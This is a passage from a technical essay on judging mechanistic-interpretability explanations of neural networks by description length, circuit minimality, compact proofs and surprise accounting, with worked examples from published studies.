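Nobody knows the right groups for the 67-million-parameter model, so Mayner measured how well a few groups could reproduce the model's predictions. The groups based on coincidence again did best, this time against two alternatives based on gradients. For example, the model continues "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to" with "her". The selected groups based on coincidence restored almost all of that prediction, while the alternatives restored almost none.

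These tests support coincidence as a source of information, but they don't support the count of bits, because Mayner set the number of groups separately rather than choosing it by description length. Coincidence scored zero on 27 artificial decompositions in which it carried no information about the true groups, while similarity of effects scored 0.36.

### Short parameters and short computations

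VPD shortens the list of parameters in use, but the computation also includes the nonlinear steps between the matrices. Suppose two subcomponents feed the same neuron, one adding 2 to its input and the other subtracting 1. If the neuron replaces negative numbers with zero, its output is 1. Alone, the first subcomponent would produce 2 and the second 0, so their separate effects don't add up to the joint one. If they fed different neurons, one could describe each effect separately. VPD's penalties are the same in both cases, although the computation with the shared neuron takes longer to explain. With 205 subcomponents in use, there are 20,910 pairs that might interact this way.

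Bushnaq and colleagues have begun to measure these interactions between subcomponents, and early results suggest the interactions are simpler than they could be. They suspect the removal test helps keep them simple, since it is hard to make many subcomponents removable if many of them interact. For now, they trace how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular prompt. The resulting graphs show where information flows, but they are not enough to compute the model's output without the model itself.

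Because of this gap, they regard short parameters as only a proxy for a short computation. They consider restricting subcomponents to rank one and penalising frequent use to be just one possible set of proxies for simple computation, and they see no reason to think these are the best ones.

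## Is the smallest circuit the one the network uses?

VPD decomposes a whole network at once, whereas circuit researchers look for the part responsible for one behaviour. As Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) note in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers generally consider smaller circuits easier to interpret. Many therefore use circuit size as a rough measure of description length, usually without converting it to bits.

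### Counting parts and counting bits

A circuit's size depends on what counts as a part. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) treat whole attention heads and neuron layers as nodes, and draw an edge wherever one node takes another's output as input. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) treat each neuron or channel as a node and each nonzero weight as an edge. Even the same circuit can have two sizes. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted circuits recorded as lists of nodes into lists of edges. One circuit had 30 edges in its published graph, but keeping everything its nodes send to the rest of the network required 587.

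To convert an edge count into bits, suppose the receiver already has a diagram of the network with E edges. Specifying which k of them belong to the circuit takes

log₂ C(E, k) bits

where C(E, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from E. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit that closes a string of Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. Its four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. There are about 350 million ways to choose 9 edges from 41, so the choice takes 28 bits, plus at most 6 bits to give the number 9.

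Circuits in ordinary language models take far more bits to specify. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its heads and neuron layers if one counts each head's three inputs separately. Its best-known circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Geng and colleagues' version of this circuit has 963 edges, and it takes about 6,250 bits to specify which ones they are.

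These bits describe where the circuit is, but not what its parts compute. Another circuit in GPT-2 small predicts the letters of acronyms using 8 of the model's 144 attention heads. Naming the 8 heads takes 42 bits, but they contain about 1.6 million weights, or 25 million bits at 16 bits per weight. A researcher replaces those weights with a sentence or two about each head, and the circuit's size doesn't include those sentences. The omission matters less when each edge is a single weight, as in the quotation circuit, where the nine weights add only 144 bits.

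### What minimality tests check

A circuit can be minimal in more than one sense. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. It outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts are 1:

| Part | What it computes |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
| v₆ | always 0 |

The two copies of x₁ cancel out, and so do v₄ and v₅, which leaves x₂ as the output. Of the 64 possible subsets of parts, 16 give exactly this output. Hadad and colleagues define four grades of minimality, from weakest to strongest:

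| Grade | Requirement | Example | Bits to name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one part is indispensable | v₁ to v₅ | 2.6 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ | 4.3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks the circuit | v₂, v₄ | 3.9 |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit works | v₁ | 2.6 |

Naming a circuit with five of the six parts takes the same number of bits as naming a circuit with one, because the sender can name the part left out. Ranking circuits by size can therefore give a different order from ranking them by bits.

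The full network relies on v₂, even though the smallest circuit, v₁ alone, omits it. Removing only v₂ from the full network makes the output wrong whenever x₁ is 1, because nothing then cancels v₃. Parameter decomposition has a stricter test, which tries every combination of removals outside the circuit. The smallest circuit that passes is v₁ to v₅, the example for the weakest grade. The circuit v₁ fully explains what the output equals, but predicting the effect of damaging the network requires all five parts.

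Stricter tests also enlarge circuits in practice. Hadad and colleagues extracted circuits from small image classifiers by removing parts one at a time for as long as the output stayed within a tolerance. On MNIST, the circuits they checked only on sample images averaged 12.6 neurons, but just 19 per cent of those circuits stayed within the tolerance for every slight change to the images. When they required proof at each removal that the circuit would pass this test, the circuits averaged 15.8 neurons and took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second.

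Shi and colleagues tested whether published circuits were minimal. They removed an edge from a circuit and measured the change in its performance. For comparison, they added a random path to the circuit and removed an edge from that path. They counted the circuit's own edge as unnecessary if removing it changed performance no more than removing most of the random edges did. The circuit for completing "Mary" and one that predicts a later year in phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" both failed this test. They could remove about 20 per cent of the edges in the first and 50 per cent in the second with little effect.

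A circuit may also leave out parts of the network that do the same job as the parts it includes. Shi and colleagues removed each circuit and tested whether the remaining network's performance was still statistically related to the original's. They found a relationship for three of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained models, so information relevant to the task remained outside those circuits. Wang and colleagues, who mapped the "Mary" circuit in 2022, had found backup heads that do little until the main heads are removed, and then take over. A search for the smallest circuit would drop these backups, since the output is correct without them. The resulting description would be accurate for normal operation, but it would wrongly imply that the network can't do the task without the main heads.

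### Every explanation of a small network

Even a perfect search for the smallest circuit may find several. The main network that Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively computes "exclusive or" (true when exactly one input is true), using two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, and kept every combination of gates consistent with the activations. The circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

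They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with a logical formula and looking for neurons that could carry out its intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced a neuron's activation with its value from another input and checked whether the network's output changed as the formula implied. They tried only two formulas and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

Counting edges can at best pick out one of the 85 circuits. It can't choose between interpretations of that circuit, because they all have the same edges. Formula length can separate some interpretations, but it can still leave a tie. In another network of the same shape, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas for exclusive or up to a fixed depth, and four of them matched. The shortest is "not both, and at least one". One neuron computes "not both", but either of two other neurons can serve as "at least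 one", so two explanations tie for shortest.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations Méloux and colleagues found rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they searched only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so networks that have to do many things may be less ambiguous. But when they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

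Méloux and colleagues conclude that simplicity can't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Measuring description length at least shows that this reason is weak, because an extra node might add a few bits, and a slightly different code could reverse that gap.

### Small circuits in weight-sparse transformers

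Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make circuits simpler by changing how the network is trained. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They chose 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they deleted as many nodes as they could while keeping the loss at or below a target. They deleted a node by fixing its activation at its average value. Their main measure of interpretability was the number of edges left, averaged over the tasks.

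By this measure, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same overall loss. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the sparse models' remaining weights can be understood individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

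Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, so they also studied three circuits by hand. One decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and then checks whether the average is high enough. This suggested that a very long list would dilute the signal and that unmatched brackets in a comment would raise it too far. Both kinds of input caused errors in the full sparse model, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. These successful predictions are better evidence that the network uses the circuit than the circuit's size is, because they concern the full model and inputs outside the original task.

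Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with small models trained on children's stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits again, and the circuits looked interpretable, but several of them did not match what the model was doing:

- Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence about a boy with "is" and one about a girl with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.
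- In one circuit for the real task, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence. In the full model, the same head focused on the name.
- Some nodes had different roles in the circuit and in the full model. One node detected questions only after pruning.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun should match the first name, but if the two names always differ in gender, choosing the opposite of the second name's gender also gives the right answer. Drori pruned one model 100 times using only sentences with names of different genders, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss. Many of them had learned the shortcut and almost always failed when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81 per cent of those same-gender sentences, so it could not have relied on the shortcut.

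Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. Early on, Drori chose to set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that the larger circuits had been more faithful. A rescaling step in the network also contributed by amplifying whatever signal remained after pruning, so a few nodes could have the effect of many. When Drori fixed the rescaling at its original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

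In the comments, a researcher working on parameter decomposition described similar results from pruning other networks. The researcher explained that a method free to delete many nodes at once can choose deletions whose effects cancel to give the desired answer. The circuit v₁ relies on this kind of cancellation, and the proposed remedy is an adversary like VPD's.

Cross-layer transcoders can also produce short but misleading explanations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network that computes its answer in several successive steps. The transcoders can replace these steps with a sum of one-step circuits that produces the same behaviour.

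### Choosing between circuits of equal size

When two circuits have the same number of edges, the choice depends on which has the smaller error. Geng and colleagues asked whether the usual error scores identify the better circuit.

To run a circuit by itself, a researcher has to replace the signals it would normally receive from the rest of the network with activations from another prompt (resampling), average activations, or zeros. Geng and colleagues scored each circuit by the KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's on 100 prompts. They then measured its behaviour on 100 other prompts, always with resampling, and usually as the share of answers that agreed with the full model's. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the better score does worse on the behaviour measure.

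Researchers altered known circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models by swapping some parts for others without changing the size. With resampling, the score misranked between 4.4 and 7.8 per cent of pairs of altered circuits, depending on the task. With zeros, it misranked 53.4 per cent of pairs on the task of predicting a later year. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score was correct 25.5 percentage points less often on average.

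Next, they ran four automated methods for finding circuits. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs on the same four tasks. The numbers in parentheses show how much worse the wrongly chosen circuit behaved on average, in percentage points.

| Method | Resampling | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 (1.8) | 23.1 (2.6) | 44.1 (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 (1.1) | 46.2 (1.5) | 37.6 (1.4) |
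| ACDC | 20.6 (0.9) | 25.2 (1.3) | 39.9 (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 (2.0) | 18.8 (4.3) | 42.9 (11.8) |

To find the cause, they restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits for 100 misranked pairs, which reversed the ranking in 96 of them. The test was fairly generous, because they tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair and needed only one to work on both sets of prompts. Still, the result suggests that the replacement signals caused many of the errors.

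With resampling, misranking does little damage. Misranked circuits from the automated methods differ by only one or two points on average, and a point is about one answer in 100 prompts. The behaviour measure also uses resampling, so it doesn't measure how the circuits would behave with their normal inputs. Replacing with zeros is a more serious problem, particularly for Edge-SP. The tolerance in a description-length criterion must therefore specify the replacement as well as the size of the error, since different replacements can admit different circuits.

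### A shorter program than the network's own

The smallest description of a behaviour could still be wrong even if it matches every output, because the network need not run the shortest program for that behaviour.

In addition modulo 113, for example, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. There are 12,769 possible input pairs, and each answer takes log₂ 113, or 6.82 bits, so a full table of answers takes about 87,000 bits. The rule for computing them takes perhaps a few dozen bits in a language that already has addition and remainders.

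Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a small transformer trained on this task used neither the table nor the rule. It worked with rotations:

1. It turns each input a into an angle, 2πka/113, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. It does this for a handful of frequencies k.
2. It multiplies these cosines and sines to get the cosine and sine of the two angles' sum. For example, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
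3. For each possible answer c, it adds up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the frequencies, and it chooses the c with the largest total.

The total is largest when c is the correct answer, because every cosine then equals 1. The network needs no separate step to compute the remainder, because adding 113 to a number rotates its angle by a whole number of full turns.

On behaviour alone, MDL selects the arithmetic rule, because both accounts are always right and the rule is shorter. When the network uses five frequencies, the rotation account needs 22 bits just to specify which five of the 56 distinct frequencies they are. The network's program isn't the shortest rotation program either, because in exact arithmetic a single frequency is enough, and specifying it takes 6 bits. But with one frequency, the correct answer would score only 0.0015 higher than the next best answer. Using several frequencies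 makes this margin much wider, so the network is more confident but gives the same answer.

The arithmetic rule is also the same for networks that do the task in different ways. Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that fairly small changes to the architecture or training settings can make a network learn a different algorithm for modular addition.

An explanation should match the network's internal steps as well as its outputs, within the chosen tolerance. From the rotation account, a researcher can predict how removing one frequency will narrow the margin, and then check whether it does. The arithmetic rule has no frequencies, so it gives no basis for such a prediction. Description length can't replace this kind of test, but it is useful for choosing among the explanations that pass.

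### Does training favour short solutions?

One reply to this objection is that training tends to produce compressible solutions, so the shortest explanation will often be close to the true one. This reply needs evidence both that training has this tendency and that a network with compressible weights has a short explanation.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, provide a theory of compressible weights. They use a two-part code based on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the parameters give the same behaviour. The code gives a short string to any behaviour that a large share of the possible weight settings produce to within an error ε:

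bits = −log₂ (share of settings within ε)

If a solution still works when its weights are imprecise, its share is large and its string is short. The share shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient, so halving ε adds about λ bits. With n data points, a sensible ε is about 1/n, and the model then takes about λ log₂ n bits. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters. This gives ½ log₂ n bits per parameter, the same as for sending the probability in the yes/no example. Neural networks can have a much smaller λ, because many changes to their weights don't affect their behaviour.

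Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They also compressed the models, for example by rounding the weights, until the loss rose by a fixed amount. Models with a larger λ were harder to compress, and for rounding the relationship was nearly linear over much of training. These results support λ as a measure of compressibility, but they don't show that training is more likely to reach a solution with a small λ than one with a large λ when both fit equally well.

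Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing that preference in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. For each of several simple artificial languages, such as strings with equal numbers of a's and b's, they started with a network that predicts the next symbol perfectly. They then modified its weights and structure with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the better networks. One version minimised the total number of bits needed to encode the network and the data. The others minimised prediction error, either alone or with a penalty on the weights' sizes (L1) or squares (L2).

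The table shows the percentage by which each final network's error on test strings exceeded the best possible value. Negative numbers are possible because the test set is finite.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then equally many b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| equal runs of a's, b's and c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| matched parentheses | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
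| matched parentheses and brackets | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| addition formulas | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

MDL gave the best result every time, but it did not always keep the correct solution. For parentheses and brackets, it replaced a perfect network of 579 bits with a flawed one of 327 bits. Encoding the training data with the flawed network took only 9 more bits, so the total description length fell by 243 bits. For the fragment of English, MDL also selected a shorter network that was 2 per cent off. When data is limited, a slightly wrong rule can be the shortest explanation even when the encoding works as intended.

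These networks came from a genetic search, whereas almost all modern networks are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts every weight in small steps. Gradient descent can't minimise this description length directly, because the length changes in jumps. Abudy and colleagues therefore tested gradient descent only with the ordinary objectives, on three of the languages, starting each run from a perfect or nearly perfect solution. Training always moved away from that solution, and the error on test strings rose. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, had found for one language that the correct solution is an optimum under MDL but not under the ordinary objectives.

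The networks also became much longer without a penalty. The one for matched parentheses grew from 148 bits to 4,876, while its error hardly changed, from 0.8 to 1.0 per cent above the best possible. Most of the increase probably comes from the code, which writes each weight as a fraction, so it is weak evidence against a preference for short solutions. A tiny adjustment can turn a short weight such as 1/10 into a fraction with many digits. Urdshals and colleagues' code ignores precision that doesn't affect behaviour, so it would probably give the two networks similar lengths.

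Neither study measures the length of an explanation. A network could have very compressible weights and still add by rotation. Its learning coefficient would then reflect how easily its architecture represents rotations, but the arithmetic rule would still be the shorter description of its behaviour.

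## Can explanations be ranked by the length of a proof or by what they leave unexplained?

The arithmetic rule for a modular-addition network is short and always right, but it contains nothing about the network's weights. A proof that this particular network adds correctly has to start from the weights and follow the network's steps. An account of the rotations the network performs might help with that proof, but the rule doesn't. This suggests ranking explanations by how much they shorten the proof.

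Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation to write a program, called a verifier, that reads a network's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy. A mathematical argument shows that the bound holds for any weights. The full proof is this argument plus a record of the verifier's run on one network. The record is much longer than the argument, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. A good explanation gives a short proof and a bound close to the true accuracy.

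Proof length measures the work of checking an explanation, which can be large even when the description length is small. For example, "try every input" takes very few bits to state but can take trillions of operations to carry out.

### From brute force to a proof that uses the mechanism

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no neuron layers, and they average 99.92 per cent accuracy.

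They reverse-engineered one of these networks and found a simple mechanism. The head pays more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the one just below it. It then copies what it attends to into the output. They wrote 102 verifiers that rely on this account to different degrees and applied them to all 151 networks.

The brute-force verifier uses no explanation. It runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences, which takes roughly 140 trillion operations and gives the exact accuracy.

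The next verifier uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Suppose the input is 5, 30, 9, 12. The maximum is 30, and the last number, 12, matters because the network gives its answer at that position. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right whenever the remaining places contain only copies of these two numbers and at most one of the others, it is also right on the original mixture. The number of cases then grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴. With further savings, this "cubic" proof takes about 34 million operations, a four-millionth of the brute-force total, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent.

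Shortening the proof further requires using the mechanism itself to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Because attention rises steadily with a number's size, the verifier can group all numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case for the group. This takes about 2 million operations, but the guarantee falls to 70.2 per cent.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
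|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, attention scores treated as nearly rank one | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| The same, with a cheaper check of the remaining error | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The averaging trick shows how much a bound can depend on the prover's skill. Suppose the verifier must find the smallest value of a sum of two terms that both depend on y. When y is 0, both terms are 0, and when y is 1, they are 10 and −10. The sum is always 0, but a verifier that minimises each term separately gets 0 − 10 = −10, because it uses a different y for each. Moving the average effect of y from one term to the other before minimising removes the error. The trick doubles the accuracy that the sub-cubic proof guarantees, without any new discovery about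 the network.

The last column of the table counts the values that the explanation leaves out and the verifier must therefore read from the network. For brute force, these are 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ in total. For the cubic proof, they are mostly the entries of three 64 × 64 tables.

### Length, tightness and understanding

Across all 102 strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, so they relied on more understanding of the network. They also gave looser bounds. Taken alone, this would suggest that understanding a network better makes the bounds looser.

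Among proofs of the same type, the trend goes the other way. Several verifiers assume that the table of attention scores has rank one, and the bounds were tighter for networks whose tables came closer to that. In the type with the clearest trend, closeness to rank one accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in the bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups reverses the trend found within each group. Shorter proofs discard more detail, and their bounds have to allow for the most harm that the discarded detail could do.

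Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs because the method optimises accuracy and simplicity directly. But it reports them as two numbers and doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. The cubic proof guarantees higher accuracy but is sixteen times longer than the sub-cubic proof, so neither is better overall. A proof can also score better on both numbers while reflecting less understanding. In the table, the rank-one proof leaves about half as many dimensions unexplained as the plain sub-cubic proof, yet it takes roughly twice as many operations and guarantees slightly lower accuracy.

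The reduction in computation grows quickly with the length of the input. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 10²¹ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof runs in under two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent.

### Small errors in the worst case

Gross and colleagues compare a proof to an extreme form of ablation that sets every unexplained part of the network to whatever value does the most damage. VPD's adversary does something similar, but Bushnaq and colleagues restrict it so that it can't exploit harmless noise. The worst case in a proof can't be restricted this way. In the earlier example of 100 idle circuits that each add or subtract 0.01, a proof that uses no other information about them must allow for a total of 1, even though the total is usually about 0.1.

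The main obstacle to shorter proofs is that the worst-case error can grow very large when separate approximations are combined. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and a rank-one approximation of the whole table has only a small error. Multiplying the matrices takes computation, so Gross and colleagues also tried approximating each matrix separately. The worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound on accuracy worthless.

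They suspect that many networks have no short, understandable reason why small errors fail to build up. If so, even a complete account of a network's algorithm might not yield a short proof. But they argue that difficulties with proofs often reflect gaps in understanding. In their own proof, the copying step was the part they could not shorten, and they did not know how the network's matrices carry it out.

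### The group-operations dispute

Researchers could compare rival explanations of networks that combine permutations by the proofs those explanations support. In the matrix account, proposed by Chughtai and colleagues in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer. It gives the correct answer the highest score.

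The coset account comes from *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, in which Stander and colleagues recreated the same setup for permutations of five and six objects. They found that the two signals entering a neuron cancel when the product belongs to a certain set, such as all permutations that send object 2 to place 4. When they don't cancel, the neuron adds evidence that the answer lies outside that set. Together, the neurons eliminate the wrong answers.

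Wu and colleagues found gaps in both accounts. The matrix account does not explain how neurons that only add numbers and zero out negative ones can multiply matrices. The coset account specifies when the signals cancel but not how strong they should be otherwise, and many signal strengths that fit it would make the network perform badly.

Their own account starts from small sets of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For five objects, the simplest set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. If the pattern is exact, a candidate answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, not on which two permutations were the input. A verifier can therefore check an idealised network by running it on a single pair of permutations.

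The rest of the proof connects the idealised network to the real one:

1. Build an idealised network from the explanation.
2. Find the margin by which its score for the right answer beats every other score.
3. Bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than that difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

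The verifier has to give a valid bound even if the explanation is false, so nobody can improve a score by asserting that the network is accurate.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects, and all reached 100 per cent accuracy. The coset verifier gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0 per cent for every network. Their own verifier gave an average bound of 50.4 per cent and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 for brute force. Its bound was near 100 per cent for about half the networks (at least 95 per cent for 45 of them) and 0 for most of the others.

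Many of the failures were networks that departed from the explanation. In some, the neurons did not all use the same direction for comparing vectors, and these networks also had higher losses and larger weights. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Without these two groups, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. A test of explanations should work this way, giving high scores to networks the explanation fits and low scores to those it doesn't.

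Wu and colleagues settled part of the dispute by proving that a neuron's input weights fit their pattern if and only if they fit both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. The earlier accounts were therefore both right about individual neurons, but neither fully described how the neurons combine. The new account also explains why networks learn one set of four-dimensional matrices more often than another of equal dimension. A full circuit takes 25 neurons for the first set and 100 for the second. This evidence would be persuasive even without the proofs.

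A bound of 0 per cent does not refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary, and that turning an informal explanation into a proof is itself informal. The score depends on the skill of whoever wrote the proof as well as on the explanation, so a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, even though a tight bound is strong evidence for it.

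Causal tests can also appear to support a false explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions that Stander's team had used to support the coset account, this time on a network where that account could not hold, and got similar results. The new account from Wu and colleagues is itself incomplete. It covers only about half the networks, although all 100 fit both earlier descriptions. The Fields Institute's *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks*, the abstract of a later talk, presents a further unification in which the conflicting circuits all implement the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

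### Proofs for larger models

People wrote all these proofs by hand, for one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to build them automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The proof works through the network layer by layer:

error after this layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

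K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 2 everywhere, an error in the first layer could grow about a thousandfold over the next ten layers. The new error arises partly because features that feed the same neuron interact, as VPD's subcomponents can. A proof that treats the features separately has to allow for this interaction.

The researchers turned this interaction into a penalty for training crosscoders. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the largest feature at each neuron originally supplied about 30 per cent of the total input from features. The penalty could raise this to 60 per cent with almost no loss in reconstruction. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron of a middle layer preserved 63 per cent of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty.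 The trade-off looked similar in Pythia models across three orders of magnitude in size. However, the proof gives an informative bound only within a single neuron layer, and the errors are still too large for it to give one for the whole model.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply formal verification to models of up to 2 billion parameters. They bound how far an SAE's or transcoder's output can depart from that of the layer it replaces when input words are swapped for synonyms, rather than bounding the model's accuracy. For GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found large gaps there, so the result was not only due to the verifier overestimating the gap.

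They then retrained one GPT-2 SAE for the worst case. The certified gap shrank by about 90 per cent, and the average number of active features fell by 81 per cent, to 13.9. Even so, they could prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would survive replacing words with synonyms. GPT-2 itself may be part of the reason, since replacing a single word changed its predicted next token in 21 per cent of cases. The verifier can't yet handle a whole model, so it starts again at each layer from a region around the activations that reworded sentences produce.

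Ladner and Althoff do not penalize the length of an explanation, so their bounds alone do not rank explanations. The bounds could provide a stricter tolerance for comparing description lengths, based on the worst error near an input instead of the average error over a dataset.

### Counting surprise instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, helped fund the compact-proofs project but does not expect provable guarantees to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the project's paper, explains that a proof must bound every interaction between parts of a network, including incidental ones, and that it is hard to prove that something has no pattern.

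People often reason well without such proofs. Someone who can't prove how often 0 appears in the digits of π can still treat the digits as random and estimate one time in ten. ARC calls this a heuristic explanation. It assumes no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out, and it can be revised when somebody finds more. A visitor to ARC applied this approach to the network that finds the largest of four numbers, estimating the errors instead of bounding them. The estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did.

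Because a heuristic explanation guarantees nothing, ARC needed another way to judge its quality. It proposed surprise accounting, which adds two quantities in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term measures how unlikely the facts in the explanation were to hold by chance. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is, given those facts.

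ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true/false inputs. It has two halves that each take all eight inputs, and a final gate that combines their outputs. The gates look random, yet the output is TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| the final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
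| also how the NOT gates are arranged | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| also how the AND and OR gates are arranged | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs carries 1 bit of surprise, like a coin flip, so the total is 256 bits. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could equally have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which leaves log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, of surprise for each output.

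Each gate input in one half has a partner in the other. The next observation is that exactly one partner in each first-layer pair has a NOT, while at later layers either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so this observation takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree, but only slightly by the time their signals reach the final gate, where the correlation is −0.125. This raises the chance of TRUE from 75 to about 78 per cent.

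Finally, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Stating this takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates, and completes the explanation. "Not both" means "at least one is not", so swapping AND with OR and negating the inputs reverses the output. The two halves therefore always have opposite outputs, so one of them is TRUE and the final OR gate outputs TRUE.

The third row of the table shows that noticing the arrangement of NOT gates lowers the total by only 0.08 bits, even though the arrangement is an essential part of the final explanation. Someone who built an explanation one observation at a time, and kept only the observations that clearly lowered the total, could easily drop this one.

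ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and copying its negation into the other, so it knows that a better explanation is unlikely. In general, ARC proposes comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. By this standard, a lookup table is good enough for a network that has only memorised facts, provided that no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

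### Surprise and the two-part code

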